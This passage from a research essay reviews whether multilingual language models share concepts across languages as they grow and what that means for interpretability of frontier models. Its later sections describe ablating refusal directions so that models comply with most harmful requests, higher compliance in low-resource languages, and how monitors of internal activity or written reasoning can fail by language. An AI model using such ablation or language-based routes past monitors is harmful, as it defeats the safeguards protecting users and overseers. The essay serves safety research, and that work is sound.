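$$S = a + b_N \log N + b_D \log D$$

Harrasse and colleagues used 20 training tokens per parameter for both of their model sizes. If $D = 20N$, the formula becomes

$$S = (a + b_D \log 20) + (b_N + b_D) \log N$$

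Comparing models of different sizes then gives only the sum $b_N + b_D$. Sharing could rise with size even if $b_N$ were zero or slightly negative, as long as longer training increased sharing enough.

For common languages, extra training may do little to increase sharing in models trained on trillions of tokens, because BLOOM's sharing levelled off early. A model takes much longer to see the same amount of text in a rare language, so extra training could still increase sharing for that language. The effects of size and training length are therefore hardest to separate for rare languages.

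### Features tied to a script

Some differences between languages may persist at any model size. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used Tang and colleagues' entropy method to find neurons and sparse features that respond mainly to one language. They then converted texts in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and repeated the search. If these units represented the language itself, the same ones should have appeared both times.

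In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the two sets was usually below 0.3. The units for romanised text also barely overlapped with those for English, so the Latin alphabet did not make the model treat Hindi as English. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. The overlap between original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai. The units seem to respond more to how a language looks than to its grammar.

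Verma and colleagues found the same separation by script in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These larger models could translate romanised text well, so they understood it, but they still used largely different language-related units for it.

This seems to conflict with Karne's result for Serbian, where texts in the two scripts shared 73% of their active features in Gemma 3 27B. But Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues selected units that respond mainly to one language. Their selection would exclude a feature that represents smallness in every language and script. People also regularly write Serbian in both scripts, whereas automatically romanised Hindi is probably rare in training data. The two findings are compatible if models share concepts between scripts but also have separate units for each script. If Claude also has such units, its greater overlap between English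 and Chinese must come from other features.

### Models that never trained together

Under the capacity argument, languages become similar inside a model because they compete for space. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, removed this competition by comparing models that were each trained on a single language. They used models from the Goldfish family in nine languages, each with 125 million parameters. The models shared no vocabulary, parameters or training text.

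The researchers gave pairs of models translated sentences and collected their hidden states in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one sentence per row. They then looked for the rotation (or reflection) $W$ that best maps one set onto the other:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert^2$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ means that the map preserves all distances and angles. On sentences not used to find the rotation, the nearest vector in the other model was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. A more flexible map that could also stretch the space did worse, at 81.4%. The models evidently arranged meanings similarly but in different directions.

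The rotation also transferred to a task it had not been fitted to. In a German prompt asking for a country's capital, Zhou and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the country's name with the rotated state for another country from the English model. The probability of the other country's capital rose in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model and about 50% for random noise. This measure counts any increase in probability, so the German model did not necessarily name the other capital, although the researchers describe the result as flipping the prediction.

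These results support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which is that models converge on the same representation of the world as they scale. Different languages describe largely the same world, so good models of any two languages should end up with similar structures. If so, models don't need to be short of parameters for their concepts to become alike, and larger models should be more alike.

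Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence for the effect of data than of size. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores rotations. Similarity rose at each step as the training text grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The parameter count changed only between 10 and 100 megabytes, so the other two increases came from more text alone. Five monolingual models from different developers, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for the much smaller Goldfish models. Because the languages and developers also differed, this comparison isn't evidence that size reduces similarity, but it gives no sign that size increases it either.

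As with Peng and Søgaard's linear maps, similar structure is weaker than sharing, because two models that need a rotation between them still have separate copies of their concepts. But joint training could make sharing easier, because a model whose languages already have similar structures only has to align them.

### What a second language does to English concepts

If all models converged on one representation of the world, learning a second language should barely change how a model represents English concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and others also learned one of eight other languages. All the models used the same architecture, tokeniser and source of English text. In separate comparisons, the researchers matched either the amount of English or the total amount of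 training, and used either the same or different English documents.

They rotated one model's hidden states to fit another's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. Then they checked where 1,000 other English concepts lay along 50 contrasts, such as the position of "wedding dress" between red and white. For contrast $i$, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{w} \left| x_w^a \cdot u_i^a - x_w^b \cdot u_i^b \right|$$

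where $x_w$ is the vector for concept $w$ and $u_i$ points from one end of the contrast to the other. Two English-only models also disagree somewhat if they start from different random values, so the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation.

In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from an English-only model than two English-only models differed from each other, although some estimates are imprecise. The differences were largest in the middle layers, where most studies find shared concepts. They were present after 500 training steps and remained when training ended at 3,000 steps. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language.

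This result limits the convergence hypothesis, at least for small models trained on about 100 million tokens. It is also consistent with a bilingual model sharing concepts between languages. If the model kept its English and Chinese concepts separate, learning Chinese would probably not move the English ones much. A shared concept has to suit both languages, so it may end up between the positions it would have had in models trained on each language alone. Mukherjee and colleagues note that their experiment does not identify the mechanism, and that competition for parameters is another possible explanation.

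Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with these differences, because a rotation can match a sentence to the right translation among thousands even if individual concepts are slightly out of place. If the convergence hypothesis is right, the differences should shrink in larger models. Mukherjee and colleagues could not check this because they tested only one size.

### An experiment that would isolate size

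Their matched design could be extended to test size. Researchers would train models of, say, four sizes on the same documents, in the same order and with the same tokeniser. They would train each size on three different amounts of text and two mixes of languages, one with very little of a language such as Swahili. With three random starting points for each combination, this makes 72 models. Each amount of text should have its own complete training run, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run would miss that stage.

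The measure of model size should exclude the table of token vectors, which holds more than half of the parameters in Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models. At one or two sizes, researchers would also need to compare deep, narrow models with shallow, wide ones to tell whether extra parameters or extra layers matter.

Researchers would measure how many features languages share by using texts that every model handles well, subtracting the overlap between unrelated texts, and repeating the count with feature dictionaries of several sizes. They would also check the results by swapping whole hidden states between languages, which doesn't require a dictionary.

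If the capacity argument is right, larger models should share less across languages than smaller ones after the same amount of text, starting with the most common languages. If larger models are better at finding general regularities, they should instead share more, particularly for Swahili. If only the training text matters, models of different sizes trained on the same text should share equally.

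Another test would compare models of different sizes that predict new text equally well. Larger models usually learn more from the same number of tokens, which could be the only reason they share more concepts across languages. If so, the difference between sizes would disappear in this comparison, and a small model could catch up with a larger one by training for longer, until it reached the limit of what it can learn.

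## What would the trend imply for interpreting frontier models?

Much interpretability research uses English text and small open models. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are far larger, usually have unpublished weights, and answer users in dozens of languages. If larger models share more concepts between languages, it is tempting to infer that the research carries over to them. Written out in full, the inference is:

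1. Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more of its active features between languages than a smaller model does, as Anthropic reported, so sharing rises with size.
2. Frontier models are larger still, so they share even more.
3. A feature that fires on the same concept in several languages does the same work in each.
4. Concepts that don't depend on language are abstract in general.
5. A finding made in English or in a small model therefore holds for a frontier model in any language.

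If larger models share more concepts across languages, a finding about one of them in English would be more likely to hold in Swahili too. But the same trend would mean that small and large models differ internally, which is a reason to be less confident that findings from small models apply to frontier models.

### From two models to a curve

Results from two models are not enough to show how overlap between languages changes with model size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's internal representations of a text and its translation overlap by 12%, and that the overlap is 25% in a model ten times as large. If every tenfold increase in size adds another 13 percentage points, the overlap will reach 51% in a model a thousand times as large as the first. If the overlap instead levels off towards 30%, most of the gain has already happened.

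The open families give little reason to expect the steeper curve. As models in these families grew, sharing between common languages stayed level or fell slightly, and the circuits for verb endings became more alike in only some families. Lim and colleagues found that larger models moved towards the language of the prompt. Frontier models are also trained differently from small ones, and training can change sharing even at a fixed size.

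No one appears to have published a comparable count for a Claude model newer than 3.5 Haiku, or for any GPT or Gemini model. According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its focus over the past year, from mainly breaking models down into interpretable components to work that could help AI safety within 18 months.

### What newer Claude models have shown

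Anthropic has published other evidence about languages in its newer models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens. To allow for directions that change their meaning between layers, it estimates how a small change to the hidden state after layer $\ell$ would, on average, change the final hidden states at that position and later ones:

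$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Normalising $J_\ell h_\ell$ and then multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token. So each token has its own direction in each layer, which makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "小" ("small"). In the middle layers, the lens returned the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readout. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed from "大" ("big") to "长" ("long"). They suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English and keeps a separate record of the output language.

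That sounds closer to the English pivot than what Lindsey and colleagues concluded about Claude 3.5 Haiku, but both experiments may show the same thing. If Sonnet 4.5, like 3.5 Haiku, has shared features that often connect more strongly to English words than to others, the Jacobian direction for "big" will overlap with them, and swapping it will change the Chinese answer under either account. Swapping Chinese words during an English prompt would be a better test, as it would be for 3.5 Haiku. The published example covers only one word.

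Results from Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that a small part of the hidden state can have most of the influence on an answer, which weakens an argument about Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues reasoned that Llama-2's middle layers could not be working mainly with English words, because word directions made up so little of the hidden state. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers tested questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They split the vector for the intermediate concept ("spider") into a part built from 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part typically held 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it for another concept's word part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the word part fixed, the success rate fell to 6%.

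The same method gives the closest comparison by size among newer Claude models. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and 70% in Opus 4.5. These tests did not compare languages. They used 50 prompts, so if each model was tested once on each prompt, the gap between Haiku and the others is eight prompts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of a model, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that rebuilds the hidden state from the description. The researchers trained such pairs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but warn that their results are not "a controlled comparison across model scale".

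One of their checks is relevant to whether languages share concepts. They translated the descriptions into French to test for a hidden code, and the states rebuilt from the translations were only slightly less accurate. The rebuilding network starts out as the first two thirds of the model's layers, so those layers can apparently turn French and English descriptions into similar vectors. However, French is an easy case, and that network's further training may have strengthened the effect.

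The autoencoders also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it switched, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. An entirely English prompt can therefore lead a model to represent another language, so an experiment in English does not always isolate how the model processes English.

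### Active in every language, but doing what?

A concept can be present in a hidden state without affecting the task at hand. In a study of Sonnet 4.5, the model received passages in, for example, Spanish, with one of four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or notice whether the passage changes language. The Jacobian lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all four, so counting active features would not have shown that the concept affected some tasks and not others. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

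*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same assumption across languages in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. It followed up *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), which had used only English prompts and English source texts to identify a few features in Gemma 2 that start translation.

Nguyen and colleagues searched for such features in four settings: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese with an instruction in each of those two languages. A feature qualified if it fired strongly and often at key positions in the prompt, and if switching it off always pushed the hidden state in nearly the same direction. In each model, 22 features qualified in all four settings. The researchers then switched off each feature or doubled its activation at the last token of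 the prompt, and scored 862 new translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

Only one feature per model had a strong effect in the expected directions, with better translations when doubled and worse ones when switched off. They tested these two features in 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Features that qualified in all four settings | 22 | 22 |
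| Features with a strong effect in the expected directions | 1 | 1 |
| COMET score before any change | 52 to 69 | 56 to 78 |
| Change when doubled | +1.0 to +7.5 | −0.4 to +2.5 |
| Change when switched off | −0.5 to −8.9 | 0.0 to −5.0 |

The Gemma 2 feature seems to control whether the model translates at all. Originally, 36% of the English-to-Chinese outputs were not in Chinese or were otherwise unusable. Doubling the feature reduced this to 22%, and switching it off raised it to 53%. Doubling it did not reliably help with summarising texts or finding names in them, so the feature is specific to translation.

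The study shows that firing in several languages is weak evidence that a feature drives a particular task. It does not show that the other 21 features do different work in different languages, since they may do the same thing in all of them but something unrelated to translation, such as marking the end of an instruction. The published results for Gemma 3 also look less clear-cut than "one in 22". Six other features changed the scores in the expected directions in all four settings, though less strongly. Switching off another feature lowered the scores by 10 to 20 points in every setting, far more than switching off the translation feature did, but it failed the test because doubling it also did harm. Nguyen and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, so several weak features might still matter together.

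Recurrence still helped narrow the search. Among 20 Gemma 2 features that qualified for English to Chinese but not in all four settings, the largest improvement from doubling was 0.65 points, compared with 4.61 for the translation feature.

### Independent of language, but not of everything else

Translation is one of many ways to change a text's form while keeping its meaning. If $T$ is such a change, a representation $f$ is independent of it when

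$$f(T(x)) \approx f(x)$$

Passing this test when $T$ is translation is only weak evidence of passing it for paraphrase, mathematical notation or computer code. Many of the features that Qwen3 shared between languages responded to how a maths solution ends. These features are independent of language but hardly abstract.

An abstract concept should also work across many tasks. To test this in Sonnet 4.5, researchers replaced "France" with "China" using the same swap for every question, and checked whether the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept,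 so the model may calculate with numbers in some other form, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them.

Safety research often depends on concepts that translate less exactly than "small". For example, what counts as a harmful request varies with law and culture. More sharing between languages is not necessarily better for such concepts, because a model with one shared concept of harm could apply an English-speaking country's norms everywhere, while a model that followed local norms could share less as a result.

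### What an interpreter could gain

If languages share a concept, researchers could find its direction once, in English, and use it in languages for which they have few labelled examples. Steering is the most promising use, since *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found that English vectors worked better than vectors from the prompt's own language. A probe, which is a classifier that reads a property off a hidden state, is more likely to fail. Suppose the hidden state is

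$$h_\ell = s_\ell\, c + z_\ell$$

where $c$ is the direction of the concept, $s_\ell$ is how strongly the model registers it in language $\ell$, and $z_\ell$ is the part specific to that language. A researcher computes a steering vector by subtracting English states without the concept from English states with it. The language part $z_{\text{en}}$ cancels out, which leaves $s_{\text{en}}\, c$. A probe with weights $w$ has no such protection:

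$$w \cdot h_\ell = s_\ell\,(w \cdot c) + w \cdot z_\ell$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe scores harmful English texts 4 and harmless ones 0, and flags anything above 2. In Thai, the model represents harm only 60% as strongly, and the language part lowers every score by 1, so harmful texts score 1.4 and harmless ones −1. The probe still separates the two groups, but the English threshold misses the harmful texts. Lowering the threshold by 1 would be just enough to catch them, and estimating that shift requires only harmless Thai texts.

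### Refusal in 14 languages

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls this behaviour in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether other languages use the same direction. They subtracted the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

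$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

To remove the direction from a hidden state, they subtracted its projection onto the unit vector $\hat{r}$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot h)$$

The test set consisted of 572 harmful prompts, machine-translated from English into 13 other languages. An automatic classifier judged the answers after translation back into English. Before any intervention, models already complied with harmful requests much more often in some languages than in others:

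| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Removing the English direction made every tested model much more compliant in the other languages, whatever their script. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect, with compliance near or above 90%. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B only reduced compliance from 58% to 28%.

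Wang and colleagues found that the directions are roughly parallel across languages, but that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They see this weak separation as a key reason why harmful requests succeed in other languages. Their measurements only partly fit that explanation. On a scale from −1 to 1, separation in Llama was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. Yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German, even though it separated the prompts more clearly in Yoruba.

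In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. With so little room for an increase in Bashkir and Tajik, Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each intervention used, where $c$ is the compliance rate:

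$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, and adding it lowered compliance to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding it still left compliance at 41% and 43%. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts were much less effective. For example, removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English from 5% to only 6%.

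Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably affect refusal in any language. This is slightly too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72% ($\Delta \approx 0.63$). Removing the English direction also affected refusal in Bashkir and Tajik, even though the directions for both languages pointed away from the English one and comparing their angles would have suggested no effect.

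This is likely because the model has one refusal mechanism, which harmful prompts in Bashkir or Tajik seldom activate. If so, researchers who compare harmful and harmless prompts in those languages will find little refusal from which to extract a direction, but the English direction can still switch the mechanism on or off. An English direction can therefore control refusal in many languages, but it does not ensure that the model will refuse harmful prompts in all of them.

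This benefit should exist in larger models even if sharing between languages does not increase with size, because models with 7 to 9 billion parameters already use much the same refusal direction in most of the languages tested.

### What could become harder

If sharing does rise with size, the concepts in small open models will be less abstract than those in frontier models. A researcher who found separate French and Chinese features in a small model might wrongly expect them in a large one. Another researcher might wrongly expect the large model to have fewer language-specific features in total. A larger model can share a greater proportion of its features and still have more unshared ones. For example, a model with 10,000 features that shares 60% of them across languages has 4,000 unshared features, while a model with 100,000 features that shares 80% has 20,000.

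A larger model can need a smaller proportion of its neurons but more of them in total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the proportion fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. The 23 models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, so the trend could change in much larger ones.

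Reading the middle layers as words could also become less informative. If shared concepts move away from English vocabulary as models grow, the logit lens will detect fewer of them. Word readouts were still useful in Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens found meaningful English words in the middle layers. But the basic form of that lens covers only concepts with a single-token name. Other concepts, including those English has no word for, will be missing from the readout or appear under the nearest available word.

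English labels carry a similar risk. In Gemma 3, features whose labels described general concepts often failed to fire on Serbian sentences that expressed those concepts. Labels can also mislead within English. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John". Natural language autoencoders produce fuller descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these often include false details and are more reliable about a text's general theme than about specifics.

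These failures matter more if models reason less in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If an English-labelled monitor of internal activity fails in Bashkir, the written reasoning may not reveal what the monitor missed.

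### Two readings of the evidence

On an optimistic reading, interpretability researchers don't need language-independent concepts to grow with model size. Models with a few billion parameters already use the same mechanisms across languages for refusing and for starting a translation, and it would be surprising if larger models lost them. The clearest failures occur in languages that a model handles badly, such as Yoruba and Bashkir, and more training text should reduce these failures. Individual neurons may also stay interpretable in larger models. Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons in open models detect harmful text better than keyword search and steer behaviour about as well as trained methods. If many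 of these neurons respond to meaning in any language, developers could build multilingual monitors without training a new one for each language.

Sceptics can reply that an average over languages is the wrong measure of safety, because an attacker chooses the language. If a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests in 13 languages and 20% in a fourteenth, its average is almost 90%, but four out of five attacks in the fourteenth succeed. The published evidence from newer Claude models is also limited to one Chinese adjective, French translations of English descriptions and a few passages in other languages, with no test like Ivanova's in a language with little training text. Frontier models may have learned such languages better, but they have also learned to do more without writing it down, so an unnoticed failure could do more harm. The neuron results that encourage optimists come from open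 models, whose training may differ from that of Claude, GPT or Gemini.

The two readings suit different purposes. A researcher explaining how a model usually answers questions in French can reasonably start from English findings, but a developer who relies on a monitor to stop misuse has to plan for the language in which the monitor works worst.

### Checks before relying on transfer

Researchers first need to establish how the model behaves in the target language before any intervention. If it cannot answer simple questions about a text, a feature may be inactive only because the model did not understand the text. If it already complies with 92% of harmful requests, removing a refusal direction can raise compliance by at most eight percentage points, so the effect needs rescaling, as in Ivanova's study.

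The interpreter should then strengthen and weaken the feature in the target language, and compare the results with those of a random change of the same size. The interpreter should also compare them with the results of changing other features that fire equally often, since most of those in Nguyen and colleagues' study did little for translation. Testing a task that the feature should not affect helps to rule out a general improvement or breakdown.

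The test languages should include some with little training text and some with other scripts. Speakers of each language should write at least some of the prompts, so that the test doesn't depend on machine translation. A probe needs its own threshold and enough test examples for each language. If it misses none of 100 harmful texts in Swahili, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a failure. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 texts with no misses.

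Using two methods with different biases is safer than using one. For example, researchers could use a sparse autoencoder and also swap whole hidden states. Swapping does not need a dictionary of features, but it cannot show which feature matters.

Wherever possible, the final test should use the frontier model itself. For closed models, the developer usually has to run it. Outsiders can test several sizes of one open model family and report whether the effect changes with size. If it is still changing between 4 and 27 billion parameters, there is no good reason to assume that it stops changing at 27 billion.

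A deployed monitor can also check both the original text and an English translation. If it flags only the translation, it has probably missed something in the original, and the developer can translate texts in that language before checking them until the monitor works on the originals directly.
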